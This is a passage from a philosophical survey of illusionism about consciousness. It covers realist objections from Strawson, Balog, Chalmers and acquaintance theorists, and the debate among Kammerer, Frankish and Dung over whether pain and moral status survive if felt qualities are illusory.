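Conversely, if Julie has the experience, she is in the state that most resembles it, so it must appear to her that she has it. People who rely on the inborn theory will therefore think that nobody can be wrong about having an experience and that nobody can have one without being aware of it. Philosophers have held both views since Descartes. Kammerer attributes them to the inborn theory, which he thinks is false because he does not believe that anything in the brain makes things appear by resembling them.

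The contradiction depends on the everyday concept of appearance. Kammerer replaces it with a functional one, on which something appears to a person if she has a momentary disposition to believe in it that her other beliefs cannot remove. In this sense, experiences can appear to exist without existing. Illusionism then seems no stranger than the view that surfaces lack the simple colours they appear to have. Kammerer accepts that in the everyday sense of "seem", it does not even seem to us that we are conscious. He thus concedes Searle's point about the ordinary word and makes illusionism depend entirely on a technical one.

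If illusionism is true, his account would explain why intelligent people still call it absurd. He admits that he has no independent evidence for the account and offers it only as a possible explanation. In its favour, he mentions that philosophers as far back as Aristotle and Epicurus thought of perception as a kind of likeness. He adds that people's untaught ideas about physics include errors, such as the belief that an inner impetus keeps a moving object going.

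A realist can explain the difficulty much more briefly by saying that people cannot imagine a false appearance of experience because there could not be one. Psychologists could ask people without philosophical training whether someone might seem to herself to be in pain and not be. If most found the idea contradictory, that would fit both explanations equally well. If most accepted it, that would count against the inborn theory Kammerer proposes, but it would also weaken Searle's claim to be stating something obvious.

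### What realists have said since

Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, argues that illusionists only move the problem when they replace the question of why experiences have seemings with the question of why experiences seem to have seemings. On Karak's view, the extra "seem" needs explaining as much as the first. Karak also asks why anyone should trust the seeming that exposes the other one as an illusion. Illusionists can answer that they infer the illusion from arguments such as the one from anomaly, not from a second act of introspection. These arguments would be just as strong for someone who had never introspected.

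Karak's criticism of Kammerer is stronger. Even a perfect explanation of why the supposed illusion is so robust would not show that it is an illusion. Kammerer does not claim otherwise. If his theory is right, it removes the appearance of contradiction and leaves illusionism possible, but illusionists still need the arguments from anomaly, causal power and debunking to show that illusionism is likely.

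Beghetto assesses three attempts by other realists to defend the claim that there is no gap. Giovanni Merlo argued in 2020 that having an experience immediately justifies a person in believing what it presents, and that when the belief is about the experience itself, it has to be true. Matt Duncan argued in 2023 that people are acquainted with their felt qualities, and that nobody can be acquainted with something that does not exist. Beghetto thinks both arguments assume the No-Gap thesis in its phenomenal sense, a sense that illusionists already say applies to nothing.

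Anna Giustina's defence starts instead from how we form concepts of our experiences. Someone who tastes a new fruit has to notice what the taste is like before she can form a concept of it. Giustina concludes that there is a primitive kind of introspection that uses no concepts. If introspective errors always come from misapplying a concept, as when the student calls cold "pain", primitive introspection cannot go wrong.

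Illusionists can say that the impression of such direct access is another part of the illusion. They can also adopt Kammerer's proposal that people form the idea of a new taste by combining an ability to recognise it with a general concept of experience that they already have. Beghetto argues that Giustina's notion of infallibility either is compatible with illusionism or prevents primitive introspection from being a source of knowledge. Awareness that involves no claim cannot be false, but then it cannot give the person who tastes the fruit the knowledge that she is aware of a felt quality and not of a physical state that she will later describe as one.

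In *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, Ross (2016) uses the no-gap intuition against realists. If felt qualities are real, facts about them do not depend on what anyone believes, so false beliefs about them should always be possible. Yet it is hard to describe a convincing case in which someone attends to her present experience and is wrong about how it feels. Illusionists can explain this easily by comparing felt qualities to fictions, which their authors cannot be wrong about. A realist might cite the student with the icicle as a counterexample, but he was frightened, had only a moment's contact, and corrected himself as soon as he paid attention. Realists have a better answer in Chalmers's view that some beliefs contain the experiences they describe, which would make those beliefs reliable even though the experiences are real.

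None of these replies shows that illusionism contradicts itself. But illusionists still have to explain how a brain could represent a feel if nothing has ever had one, a problem Frankish acknowledged when he first answered the objection. Robinson (2023), in *Dis-Illusioning Experiences*, argues that Pereboom, Frankish and Kammerer have all failed to solve it. Kammerer's proposal is the most specific of the three. He builds the concept of an experience of red from the ability to recognise red surfaces and an inborn concept of experience. But he defines experience by the way it makes things appear to someone, and a realist will ask how people came to understand "appear" in the everyday sense if nothing has ever appeared to them that way.

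## The objection that experience is a datum no theory may deny

Many realists think that illusionists deny something everyone knows, even if illusionism can be stated without contradiction. These realists hold that a theory of consciousness has to start from the fact that people have felt experiences, much as a theory of the tides has to start from the fact that the sea rises and falls. They say illusionists deny this fact instead of explaining it.

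Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, raises this objection against Dennett. When Dennett says that seeing red involves nothing beyond certain functional states, almost everyone answers that it also involves the redness itself. Dennett replies that this conviction is not evidence, and Love asks what people's reports of their experience are evidence of, if not the redness. Dennett did answer this question, saying that the reports are evidence of what people believe about their experience and of whatever in the brain makes them believe it. Love thinks that no science can explain felt qualities, because scientists can work only with what any observer could check. If that is right, illusionists do no worse than other scientific theorists in leaving the redness out, and they go wrong only when they deny that it exists.

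Frankish thinks the objection begs the question. He says a theory has to explain the thing we call conscious experience, and the two sides disagree about whether that includes felt qualities or only the illusion of them. So realists need a reason for counting felt qualities among the data.

### Strawson and the Deniers

The philosopher Galen Strawson put the objection most fiercely in "The Consciousness Deniers" (*The New York Review of Books*, 2018), where he called the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made. He says that anyone who has smelled something, been in pain or suddenly remembered a missed appointment knows what experience is. If people ask what it is, he suggests telling them that they know from their own case, and perhaps giving them a sharp kick as an example.

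Strawson's "Deniers" include behaviourists and functionalists who say that they believe in consciousness and are only reducing it to something else. Reducing a thing normally doesn't deny that it exists. Chemists who learn that chemical processes are physical still believe in chemical processes. Strawson responds by imagining a theory that consciousness is really just pizza. Pizza exists, so a pizza theorist can say that consciousness exists. But we know what experience is like, and we know that it isn't pizza, so the pizza theorist is in effect denying that experience exists. Strawson thinks that people who say consciousness is just behaviour are doing the same. He admits that this formally begs the question, but says that begging the question is sometimes the correct response.

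The pizza theory shows that someone can deny a thing while claiming to reduce it, but it doesn't show that functionalists do this. We have no reason to think that pizza makes people wince or say that a tooth is throbbing, whereas functional states are defined as the states that cause such behavior. Strawson's argument therefore works only if we know that experience is more than whatever causes this behavior. He thinks we do know this, because with experience "the having is the knowing".

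Dennett replied that consciousness exists but "just isn't what most people think it is". He thought the illusion was the philosopher's belief that we are directly acquainted with certain fundamental properties of experience. He found it strange to think that anyone could learn the essential nature of something merely by undergoing it. He compared this to some people with cancer thinking they know something fundamental about the disease because they have it. They do know how it seems to them, but nobody would use this to dispute medical research.

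The comparison with cancer is not quite fair, because Strawson's claim is about how an illness feels, not the illness itself. Dennett's better point is that people do not learn through introspection that having an experience is enough to know its nature. This view is a theory about how people know their experience, and Dennett has a rival theory.

Strawson answered by quoting Dennett's remark, in *Consciousness Explained*, that we are all zombies. Dennett had added a footnote saying that it would be dishonest to quote the remark out of context, so Strawson supplied several more passages. He argued that a zombie is fully conscious in Dennett's sense, because it processes information and behaves as a person does, so when Dennett says consciousness exists, he means something a zombie has. This is a fair reading, and Frankish openly accepts the same consequence. But it doesn't settle the disagreement,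 because Dennett thinks a zombie would lack nothing that we have.

Strawson also tries to explain how the Deniers went wrong. He is a physicalist, and thinks they share Descartes's assumption that we know enough about matter to be sure that experience is not physical. People in Descartes's day thought of matter as small particles that collided and hooked together, and it was hard to see how such particles could feel anything. Strawson notes that physicists have since given up this picture. Like the Russellian monists, he thinks physics leaves open what matter is like in itself. This weakens the argument from anomaly, but illusionists can still reply, as Frankish did to Goff, that a hidden inner nature explains nothing that people do or say.

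### Balog's a priori argument

Balog also finds illusionism absurd, but she offers an argument, based on her view that the concept of an experience contains the experience. If she is right, the concept of a pain cannot occur without the pain, so illusionists are wrong to believe that it can.

Balog thinks illusionists overlook this because they describe introspection from outside, using terms like "representation" and "conceptual role". She says their claim in the first person is "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist", where q is an experience. She also considers a more charitable version, "I am aware of what appears to be q but q doesn't exist". She replies that the speaker can understand the words "what appears to be q" only by being aware of something that appears to be q, and that with experience, appearance and reality are the same.

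An illusionist would not accept the first version as a statement of the view, because "aware of" normally implies that the thing one is aware of exists. Macbeth would say that he seemed to see a dagger, not that he was aware of one that did not exist. The charitable version avoids this problem, but Balog rejects it by assuming that an experience cannot appear other than as it is. As Beghetto pointed out, illusionists deny this assumption in the sense the argument needs.

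Balog defends the assumption with Descartes's point that he could not be mistaken about his own thinking. If you reflect on your thought that new intelligent species might come into being, you cannot be wrong about having it or confuse it with one about maple syrup, because the thought is part of your reflection on it. She thinks your awareness of being angry works the same way. Illusionists who doubt this must explain why we can still be sure what we are thinking, since without that certainty nobody could rely on any reasoning. She allows that people are often wrong about their motives or how much they see at the edge of vision, but not about an experience they are attending to now.

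Illusionists can explain the difference. Nobody can judge "I am thinking that new species might come into being" without thinking of new species coming into being, so the judgement is true whenever someone makes it. The judgement "I am having a red feel" requires the *concept* of a red feel. Making that judgement guarantees its truth only if the concept contains a red feel, as Balog believes. She calls this feature of the concepts indisputable, but Frankish rejects it, so her argument depends on her theory of concepts.

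She also replies to the point that illusionism sounds consistent when a scientist states it. "Water is not H₂O" sounds consistent too, but since water is H₂O, it expresses the same claim as "water is not water" and so cannot be true. An illusionist can accept this principle but deny that it applies here. "My brain represents a felt quality that nothing has" does not express the same claim as "I am aware of a felt quality that does not exist", just as "Macbeth's brain represents a dagger" does not mean that there is a dagger he is aware of.

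### The Moorean argument

Chalmers's argument needs no theory of concepts. It takes its name from the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1939 offered to prove that there is an external world by showing his hands. Here is one hand, he argued, and here is another, so there are at least two external objects. Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, sets out Chalmers's version roughly like this:

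1. Some people feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

According to this objection, we are more certain that people feel pain than we could ever be of the premises of a philosophical or scientific argument against it, so we can tell in advance that any such argument contains a mistake. The objection is therefore not meant to answer the case for illusionism point by point.

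Whether it works depends on what "feel pain" means. Illusionists agree that people feel pain in a functional sense. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism* (2022), Kammerer wrote that when people sincerely say they are in pain, something is going on that resembles what goes on in others who say so. It makes them cry and scream, and it is awful. He denies only that it has the felt quality introspection seems to represent. The two meanings affect the premises differently:

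| Meaning of "feel pain" | "Some people feel pain" | "Strong illusionism implies that nobody feels pain" |
|---|---|---|
| Be in a state with the causal role of pain | Both sides accept it | Both sides can reject it |
| Have an experience with a felt quality | Realists accept it and illusionists deny it | Both sides accept it |

The argument therefore threatens illusionists only on the second meaning, the one on which they deny that people feel pain. Chalmers thinks this is the ordinary meaning, because if our everyday concept of experience were functional, the hard problem would be much easier to dismiss. He concedes that illusionists may accuse him of begging the question when he claims that there is pain, since perhaps there only seems to be.

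Daniel Stoljar, who defends a similar argument about seeing a red object, denies that it begs the question. He says that someone can know she is in pain without first deciding whether illusionism is false, just as Moore can know he has hands without first deciding whether sceptics are right. This seems right about Ann and her toothache. But before doing any philosophy, she may know only that she is in pain and that it is awful, which an illusionist also accepts.

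Unlike Chalmers, Loginov thinks that Moore's own argument succeeds, because hands are part of common sense. He argues that phenomenal consciousness is not. The survey evidence on ordinary people's intuitions is mixed but gives him some support. If he is right, common sense supports the sentence "some people feel pain" but not the interpretation of it that Chalmers needs.

### How obvious it has to be

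Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, grants Chalmers more than Loginov does. He accepts that illusionists deny something that seems obvious, and asks how certain it would have to be for the Moorean argument to work. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Common sense may be enough to refute a purely philosophical doctrine, but not a theory with strong scientific support.
2. The case for illusionism is partly scientific.
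3. So the realist needs a stronger kind of certainty that people feel pain, which should survive even a good scientific argument against it.
4. Realists cannot defend their claim to this certainty without relying, at some point, on a disputed theory of knowledge.
5. Theories that would support the claim imply that illusionism is false.
6. So the argument begs the question.

Kammerer illustrates the first step with simultaneity. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, whether two events happen at the same time depends on the observer's state of motion. This contradicts the seemingly obvious belief that two events either happen at the same time or don't, but the belief's obviousness doesn't refute the theory. The realist therefore needs a stronger certainty, which Kammerer calls "super-Moorean".

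The fourth step repeats one exchange at higher and higher levels. Suppose a realist says it is super-obvious that people have felt pains. An illusionist answers that people would be just as convinced if they had none, and that a special relation to our experiences that guaranteed this certainty would be as anomalous, and as useless in explaining what we say, as the felt qualities themselves. If the realist replies that it is super-obvious that the first claim is super-obvious, the illusionist gives the same answer about this second claim. People may have intuitions about one or two levels, but hardly anyone has an intuition about the tenth. There the realist has to bring in a theory, for instance that we are acquainted with our experiences in a way that rules out error.

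Schwitzgebel compares this with an argument of David Hume's about arithmetic. Since merchants make mistakes in long sums, Hume reasoned, we should have a slight doubt even about a simple one, such as 7 + 5 = 12. We should also have a slight doubt about our estimate of that doubt, and so on, until no confidence remains. Schwitzgebel thinks Hume's conclusion does not follow, partly because endless doubts can add up to a small total. If the first doubt takes away 5 per cent of your confidence and each later one takes half as much as the one before, the loss is

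5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 per cent,

and your confidence never falls below 90 per cent. Higher doubts can also restore confidence, if you decide that you doubted too much lower down. Or you can simply stop, since a claim may be obvious enough without being obvious at every level.

Kammerer replied that Hume had only a general worry about mistakes, whereas illusionists have positive arguments, which apply at each level and always push in the same direction. He also said his point was that common sense gives out after some number of levels, not that the levels are endless. Schwitzgebel doubted that any special relation was needed, since very high justified confidence might be enough. He also suggested that whatever is obvious may automatically be obviously obvious. If true, this principle would stop Kammerer's argument even if the principle were not itself obvious. Kammerer thought the principle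 was contentious, and that a realist who relied on it would no longer be arguing from common sense.

Stopping seems the best of the replies, since people know that it is raining without knowing anything about the tenth rung. But it achieves less than the Moorean argument was meant to. If realism is true, someone who stops there may well be justified in believing that she has felt pains and in ignoring arguments to the contrary. She would be just as convinced if realism were false, and she would be wrong. So the reply may justify her own belief, but it gives an illusionist no reason to share it.

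Loginov questions the comparison with Einstein instead. Galileo and Einstein made predictions that observers later confirmed, and their theories shaped whole fields of research. Illusionists cannot yet claim this for their theory. If the arguments for illusionism are weaker than the arguments against absolute simultaneity, ordinary certainty might be enough to resist them. Kammerer could answer that scientists sometimes have to choose between theories that make the same predictions, and choose the simpler one. Loginov accepts this but thinks it unclear whether illusionism is simpler overall. His doubt is reasonable, but it turns the Moorean argument into an ordinary comparison of evidence, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

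### Acquaintance

Many realists would willingly rely on a theory of knowledge, because they think it is true. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that we are acquainted with anything of which we are directly aware, without needing to infer it or know any truths about it. Chalmers holds that we are acquainted with our own experiences, and that this awareness does not reduce to any mechanism in the brain. On his view, having a red experience justifies the belief that one is having it. Without the experience, the belief would lack its main justification, whatever its cause.

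Martine Nida-Rümelin holds that having an experience and being aware of having it are the same thing, so they cannot fail to match. If she is right, Shabasson's chamber, in which someone suffers agony but is aware of it as pleasure, is impossible.

Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, uses acquaintance to answer the debunking argument, according to which our beliefs about consciousness are unjustified if they can be explained without it. Maung first argues that this could show at most that the beliefs are unjustified, and an unjustified belief can still be true. A thirsty traveller in a desert might believe out of wishful thinking that there is water ahead, and there might happen to be some.

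Maung also thinks that experience and judgement can vary independently. A newborn baby presumably has experiences before it can make judgements about them. Someone who watches a white box while the light on it slowly turns red may go on judging the box to be white, although its look has changed. People with blindsight can identify things in part of their visual field without any experience of seeing them. Their judgements might be no richer than those of someone with very blurry sight, but only the person with blurry sight has visual experience.

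These examples work better against someone who thinks seeing consists only of judgements than against Frankish. He also believes in detailed sensory states, and can say that the baby has them, that the viewer's visual system registers the changing light, and that blurry sight has many effects on the person that blindsight lacks. But he denies that any of these states has a felt quality, whereas Maung thinks each of us can tell from our own case that they do.

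This leaves the problem of the traveller. If experiences do not cause our beliefs about them, the truth of those beliefs seems to be luck. Maung concedes for the sake of argument that experiences do not cause these beliefs, and proposes a different connection, taken from the philosopher Brie Gertler. When you say "that house has an interesting history", the house helps to cause your judgement, but when you think "this experience is vivid", the experience is part of the judgement, like a phrase inside quotation marks. A part does not cause its whole, but the whole could not exist without it. So the experience helps to explain why the judgement has its content, and the truth of the judgement is no longer an accident.

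If our judgements contain experiences in this way, the debunking argument fails, but someone still has to show that they do. Maung allows that we can conceive of a zombie twin who makes the same judgements without any experience in them. If asked how you know that you are not the twin, you can only say that you are acquainted with your experience, and the twin would say the same words. Chalmers would reply that the twin does not have the same *belief*, and that you have evidence the twin lacks. He is right if realism is true, but an illusionist thinks you are already in the twin's position.

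### What acquaintance costs

Frankish complains that nobody has explained what acquaintance is, and asks how we could be aware of a quality that we are not representing. His representational zombie could not think about her felt qualities, remember them or mention them. This creates a dilemma for the realist. Suppose Ann is acquainted with the throb of her toothache. For this to affect what she tells the dentist or remembers tomorrow, some state of her brain has to carry the information to the systems for speech and memory. That state is a representation, and it could be wrong. If nothing carries the information, Ann's acquaintance may be perfect, but it makes no difference to anything she thinks or says, including her claim to be acquainted with a throb.

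Another problem is what kind of subject could be acquainted with experience. The parts of a brain affect one another by sending signals, and signals can go wrong. If Ann grasps the throb with no signal in between, it is hard to identify her with her brain or with any system in it. She begins to look like a subject distinct from her body who is directly aware of qualities. Some realists would accept this, and Nida-Rümelin has argued for such a dualism on other grounds. But it is a serious problem for physicalists, and for anyone who adopted acquaintance only to avoid illusionism.

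Physicalists such as Balog can assume less by saying that an experience is part of the thought about it. One brain state can be part of another without any signal passing between them, and this requires no extra subject. But being part of a thought is not obviously the same as being known through it. Many features of the neurons involved in a thought are also part of it, and the thinker is aware of none of them. Balog would have to explain what makes the felt quality different.

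Realists may fairly reply that illusionists have an unexplained relation of their own, since they have not shown how a brain could represent a felt quality that nothing has ever had. Frankish concedes that this is a major challenge, but he thinks scientists can work on it, whereas explanation stops at acquaintance. Explanations have to stop somewhere, so this will not trouble someone like Chalmers, who expects experience to be a basic feature of the world.

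### Where the argument stops

Balog wrote that the question comes down to how much authority we give to introspective awareness and how much to scientific theorising. Frankish quotes the remark with approval and chooses science. Realists take it as basic that having an experience is enough to know that one has it, while illusionists take it as basic that people know their own minds only through representations, which are sometimes wrong. If a realist points to a toothache, the illusionist treats the conviction that it has a feel as a product of introspection that needs explaining. The realist then replies that explaining the conviction leaves out the toothache.

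Neither realists nor illusionists can use the basic premise to persuade the other side, but some people on each side hold their position less firmly than others. Balog says that no evidence from neuroscience could dislodge her knowledge of her own experience. Schwitzgebel believes in experience too, but he does not claim absolute certainty about anything, and he allows that we might be able to doubt even that we are having some experience or other. A sufficiently good theory could in principle change his mind. Frankish hopes that a successful research programme would gradually weaken the realist's intuition, and meanwhile asks people only to test the programme. Dennett likewise recommended trying the mundane explanations of consciousness before the extravagant ones. A realist can accept that as advice about what to investigate first, as Chalmers does when he urges everyone to work on the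 meta-problem.

Illusionists can also be persuaded to change their view, though not by being told to attend to their pains. Kammerer rests his case on the arguments from anomaly and coincidence. If someone showed how a felt quality could be physical and could cause what people say about it, both arguments would fail, and he would have much less reason to deny that people have felt pains.

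## What the denial means for pain and moral status

Most people think that pain matters because of how it feels. If illusionists are right, no pain has ever had the feel that people think it has, and it can seem to follow that pain does not matter. Three claims bring out the difficulty:

1. Only conscious beings have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake.
2. Nothing is phenomenally conscious.
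3. Some beings have moral status.

If "conscious" in the first claim means "phenomenally conscious", the three claims cannot all be true. Illusionists accept the second, so they must either reject the first, at least in that sense, or conclude that nobody matters. Realists can keep the first and third and treat the conflict as a reason to reject illusionism. Galen Strawson argued that if the Deniers are right, there has never been any suffering, in spite of disease, famine and torture. His complaint starts from pain, as the Moorean argument does, but it concerns illusionism's consequences for ethics.

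### Balog's Zombie-Mary

Balog thinks illusionism is harmful as well as false. She imagines Zombie-Mary, a version of Jackson's scientist who knows everything about human biology and information processing but has no feelings. Zombie-Mary feels no horror, sadness or even morbid curiosity when she sees a roadside accident. Balog says Zombie-Mary does not understand that pain is bad, because people understand badness through their own experience of suffering. If illusionists are right, we are all like Zombie-Mary, our moral concepts are illusory, and none of us can suffer in the sense that makes someone a proper object of moral concern.

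Balog fears that people who accepted this would come to see one another as most of us see robots. "If one doesn't believe in moral worth, one will stop caring," she writes. She cites a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, who found that the more capacity for experience people attribute to a creature, the more they want to avoid harming it.

The example of Zombie-Mary is less clear than it looks. Balog says that she is a physical duplicate of the original Mary, so her heart races when she sees the accident, and she runs to help if the original Mary would. Someone who looks on coldly is not a duplicate of a person who would be horrified. Balog suggests that doubtful readers imagine someone who perceives normally but has no emotional experience, but this leaves open whether that person lacks the emotional reactions or only their feel. It is easy to agree that someone without the reactions knows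 nothing of value, but this is much less obvious for someone who has all of them.

The 2007 study does not strongly support Balog's fear either. It measured whether people attribute experience to a creature, not what they think experience is, and an illusionist still attributes experience to an injured dog. To test the fear, psychologists would have to find out whether people become less caring when they accept illusionism. Balog also concedes that if illusionism were true, we would have to accept the damage to our moral outlook for the sake of truth. So her moral objection is a reason to be careful about promoting illusionism, not evidence that it is false.

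### Piotr's nights

An illusionist can share some of Balog's concern. Kammerer (2019), in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness*, argues that illusionists have to say whether value depends on felt qualities, and that every answer raises problems. He defines Phenomenal Value as the claim that some common felt qualities, such as the feel of pain, are enough by themselves to make a situation good or bad, or would be if they existed. Exclusive Phenomenal Value is the further claim that nothing else can do this. An illusionist can accept either claim, just as someone who does not believe in dragons can agree that they would be frightening.

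To support the first claim, Kammerer describes a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. In the morning he remembers nothing, and the pain has no effect on his character or behaviour. Piotr's nights seem plainly bad, and the reason seems to be how he feels, since the case excludes bad memories and most other possible reasons.

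Support for the second claim comes from imagining a world of zombies. Some people think that nothing in such a world would matter, but Kammerer finds his own intuitions unclear. He therefore gives illusionists three options:

| Option | Phenomenal Value | Exclusive Phenomenal Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilist | Accept | Accept | Nothing in the world is good or bad in itself |
| Moderate | Accept | Reject | Some things matter, but pain is probably less bad than people think |
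| Conservative | Reject | Reject | Pain may be as bad as people think, but illusionists must explain why Phenomenal Value seems true |

The moderate can say that Piotr's zombie twin also has bad nights, because the twin desperately wants his state to stop. But on the moderate view, the feel of a pain would add to its badness. If no pain has ever had a feel, then actual pains lack that added badness, and so torture and factory farming are less bad than people think. A moderate could avoid this result by claiming that the physical side of pain always happens to supply exactly as much badness as the feel would add, which Kammerer calls an "amazing coincidence".

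The moderate result might make less practical difference than it seems to. Someone who values only the states that people take to be felt could reduce the value of all of them in the same proportion, and every comparison between them would stay the same. But someone who also values knowledge or natural beauty for its own sake would have to give pain less weight against these.

### Keeping the value and changing its basis

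Dung and Frankish both defend conservative answers, on which pain is as bad as people suppose but its badness was never due to a felt quality. Frankish examines how people imagine Piotr. He himself recalls the worst pain he has ever had, supposes that Piotr's is worse, and tells himself that this pain is irreducibly subjective. He compares this to imagining a creature animated by a vital force, which amounts to imagining an ordinary living thing and adding a theory about it. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a complex functional state. Piotr and his twin are then in the same state, described in two ways, so their nights are equally bad. The twin's nights seem less bad only because people imagine him by thinking of a few desires and judgements, which leaves out most of what goes on in someone in agony.

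Frankish also tries to imagine Piotr having only the feel of pain. Piotr would not be tense or afraid, would not want relief, and would not even believe that he is in pain, since these are all functional states. Frankish doubts that he can imagine such a condition as excruciating, and he thinks it would be less bad than having all the reactions without the feel.

Kammerer's counterexample is Andrei, whose nightly state is physically and functionally just like Piotr's but feels like bliss. Kammerer finds it obvious that Andrei is better off, but the two would be equally badly off if pain were bad only because of people's reactions to it. Frankish could answer that anyone who pictures Andrei in bliss is also picturing him relaxed and content, although Andrei is desperate for the hour to end. Both examples ask us to separate a feeling from reactions that always go with it in real life, so our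 intuitions about them aren't strong evidence.

In Frankish's view, pain is bad because of what it does to us. It seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts, and leaves us helpless, anxious and desperate for relief. He counts these reactions as part of the pain, not as later consequences, so the pain is bad in itself. A realist will ask why anxiety and desperation should be bad if they, like pain, have no phenomenal feel. Frankish says his account is only a sketch, but that we can do ethics without a complete one, because people with very different theories of pain agree that it is bad.

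### Which animals have the states that matter

Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, applies the conservative answer to animals. Scientists and philosophers disagree about which animals are phenomenally conscious, and illusionism implies that none are. Dung thinks illusionists should instead ask which animals have quasi-phenomenal properties, the physical properties that people mistake for felt qualities. Illusionism doesn't settle that question, and Dung argues that these properties have all the value that people attributed to felt qualities.

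One of his arguments comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a 2017 report on moral status for the funder Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser describes spraining his ankle while playing soccer and not noticing for five seconds before the pain came flooding in. He hoped that nothing like *that*, whatever it was, ever happens to fish. If fish undergo only what happened to him in the first five seconds, he was not sure he cared. Dung points out that such a judgement refers to a state without saying what it is, so it still refers to that state even if the state turns out to have no felt quality. According to Kammerer, Muehlhauser was reporting an intuition, not his considered view.

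Dung also argues that any case that seems to show that felt pain is bad shows equally well that quasi-phenomenal pain is bad. If illusionism is true, everyone we have ever seen suffering was in a quasi-phenomenal state. Finally, he argues that illusionists' other options have consequences that are hard to accept.

The last argument is the weakest, because an unwelcome conclusion can be true. The argument from Muehlhauser's ankle is better, but it shows only what the judgement is about, not that the judgement is correct. A prospector who says of something glittering in a stream, "Whatever that is, it's valuable," has referred to something real, but he is wrong about its value if it is fool's gold.

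In 2016 Brian Key argued that fish do not feel pain, although Dung reports that a clear majority of the researchers who commented on his article thought that some fish do. A radical realist asks whether being hooked feels like anything to a trout, and treats the trout's brain and behaviour only as clues to the answer. Frankish thinks it is odd to base moral status on such a feeling. He compares it to basing an economy on a hidden essence of value that is only loosely connected to what people will pay.

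Dung would ask whether the trout is in states like those that people in pain misrepresent as felt. The trout need not misrepresent them, because neither Dung nor Frankish thinks a creature must be able to introspect to have a state that matters. So researchers would study how the hook affects the trout's attention, its motivation and its efforts to escape. They might find that the trout has only some of the relevant properties, which would make its pain a borderline case. Dung thinks the properties are probably a varied collection, and if so, he expects borderline cases. But a single mechanism, such as one that makes information available throughout the brain, might produce most of the properties, and many animals may lack that mechanism.

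Frankish would place the trout in what he calls consciousness space, a map of the different ways creatures sense and react to things. The moral question is then how we should care about the trout, not whether we should. He thinks realists cannot say this, because on their view a creature either has an inner life or has none. But this objection works only against radical realists, since conservative realists can allow borderline cases and so could use the same map.

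### Dropping sentience

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), rejects the conservative answer and argues that sentience, the capacity for phenomenal states, should no longer be the basis of ethics. He says people treat sentience as a "magic bullet", a single property that separates the creatures that matter a great deal from those that matter little or not at all, but disagree about what it is and which creatures have it. He compares this to basing ethics on the will of God, when many people agreed that they should obey God but disagreed about what he wanted and how anyone could know.

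Kammerer assumes that the mind is wholly material and that introspection misdescribes experience, which leaves only strong and weak illusionism. He thinks that sentience fails as a basis for ethics on both views, and that replacing felt qualities with quasi-phenomenal ones does not help. One of his two arguments concerns animals that are unlike us:

1. If the mind is material, "consciousness" refers to whatever physical process people are detecting when they introspect.
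2. That process has many properties, and other creatures will share some of them but not others.
3. So in many cases there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious.
4. A creature's moral status should not depend on something that is often not a matter of fact.
5. So consciousness cannot be the basis of moral status.

Suppose that in humans the process makes information available throughout the brain and also involves a certain kind of activity in the cortex. A creature might have the first property but not the second. Scientists could then know everything about its brain and still have to decide whether to call it conscious. Kammerer thinks the same would be true of some machines.

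Dung replied in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, and Kammerer (2024) answers him point by point in *Sentientism still under threat*. Dung accepts that consciousness could not have its usual moral role if it were indeterminate in many cases, but he denies that it is. He thinks the word "consciousness" comes with shared assumptions that narrow down what it refers to. For example, people assume that a brain as complex as a human's is normally enough for consciousness, and that in most cases there is a fact about whether a creature is conscious.

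Kammerer answers with a story about identical twins who each introduce themselves to him as Bob. He assumes that he knows one man and that Bob is always either in the room or not, but this does not make "Bob" the name of just one twin. The other shared assumptions do not settle the matter either, because they conflict. Many people think a nation whose citizens imitated the workings of a brain would not be conscious, which suggests that consciousness depends on neurons. Many also think they would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon parts that did the same job, which suggests that consciousness does not depend on them.

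Dung's position here is awkward because in 2022 he expected quasi-phenomenal properties to have borderline cases and suggested that moral status might also come in degrees. If that is right, an illusionist does better to reject the fourth step than the third. There might be no fact about whether the trout is conscious but many facts about how it responds to the hook, and those responses could be what matters morally. This is roughly Frankish's view. Kammerer defends the fourth step by arguing that moral decisions would otherwise be arbitrary. But a decision based on how strongly the trout resists the hook would not be arbitrary, even if the trout were a borderline case of consciousness.

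### Whether to trust introspection about value

Kammerer's other argument would still apply if every animal were clearly conscious or clearly not:

1. People believe that felt pain has a special importance mainly because introspection seems to show them directly how bad it is.
2. Introspection is wrong about what pain is.
3. If introspection is wrong about what pain is, people should not put much trust in what it tells them about pain's value.
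4. So they have much less reason than they thought to believe that felt pain has a special importance.

For Kammerer, the belief that pain matters loses its privileged position and becomes one moral conviction among others. Such convictions can be wrong, as when most ancient Greeks saw nothing wrong with slavery, but Kammerer does not conclude that pain is unimportant.

Dung accepts that introspection is wrong about the nature of pain but rejects the third step, because he thinks introspection is still a fair guide to which state a person is in. He thinks it goes wrong when it presents experience as non-physical. The judgement that pain is bad does not conflict with physicalism, so he counts it as reliable.

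One of Kammerer's replies is that people thought they could be certain that pain is bad, and certainty is easier to undermine than ordinary confidence. Similarly, finding an error in the Bible is more troubling for someone who thinks it is the infallible word of God than for someone who thinks it contains some historical truth. Another reply is that pain's badness seemed certain because people seemed to be directly acquainted with pain. Illusionists deny that people have this acquaintance, so they have a specific reason to doubt the certainty.

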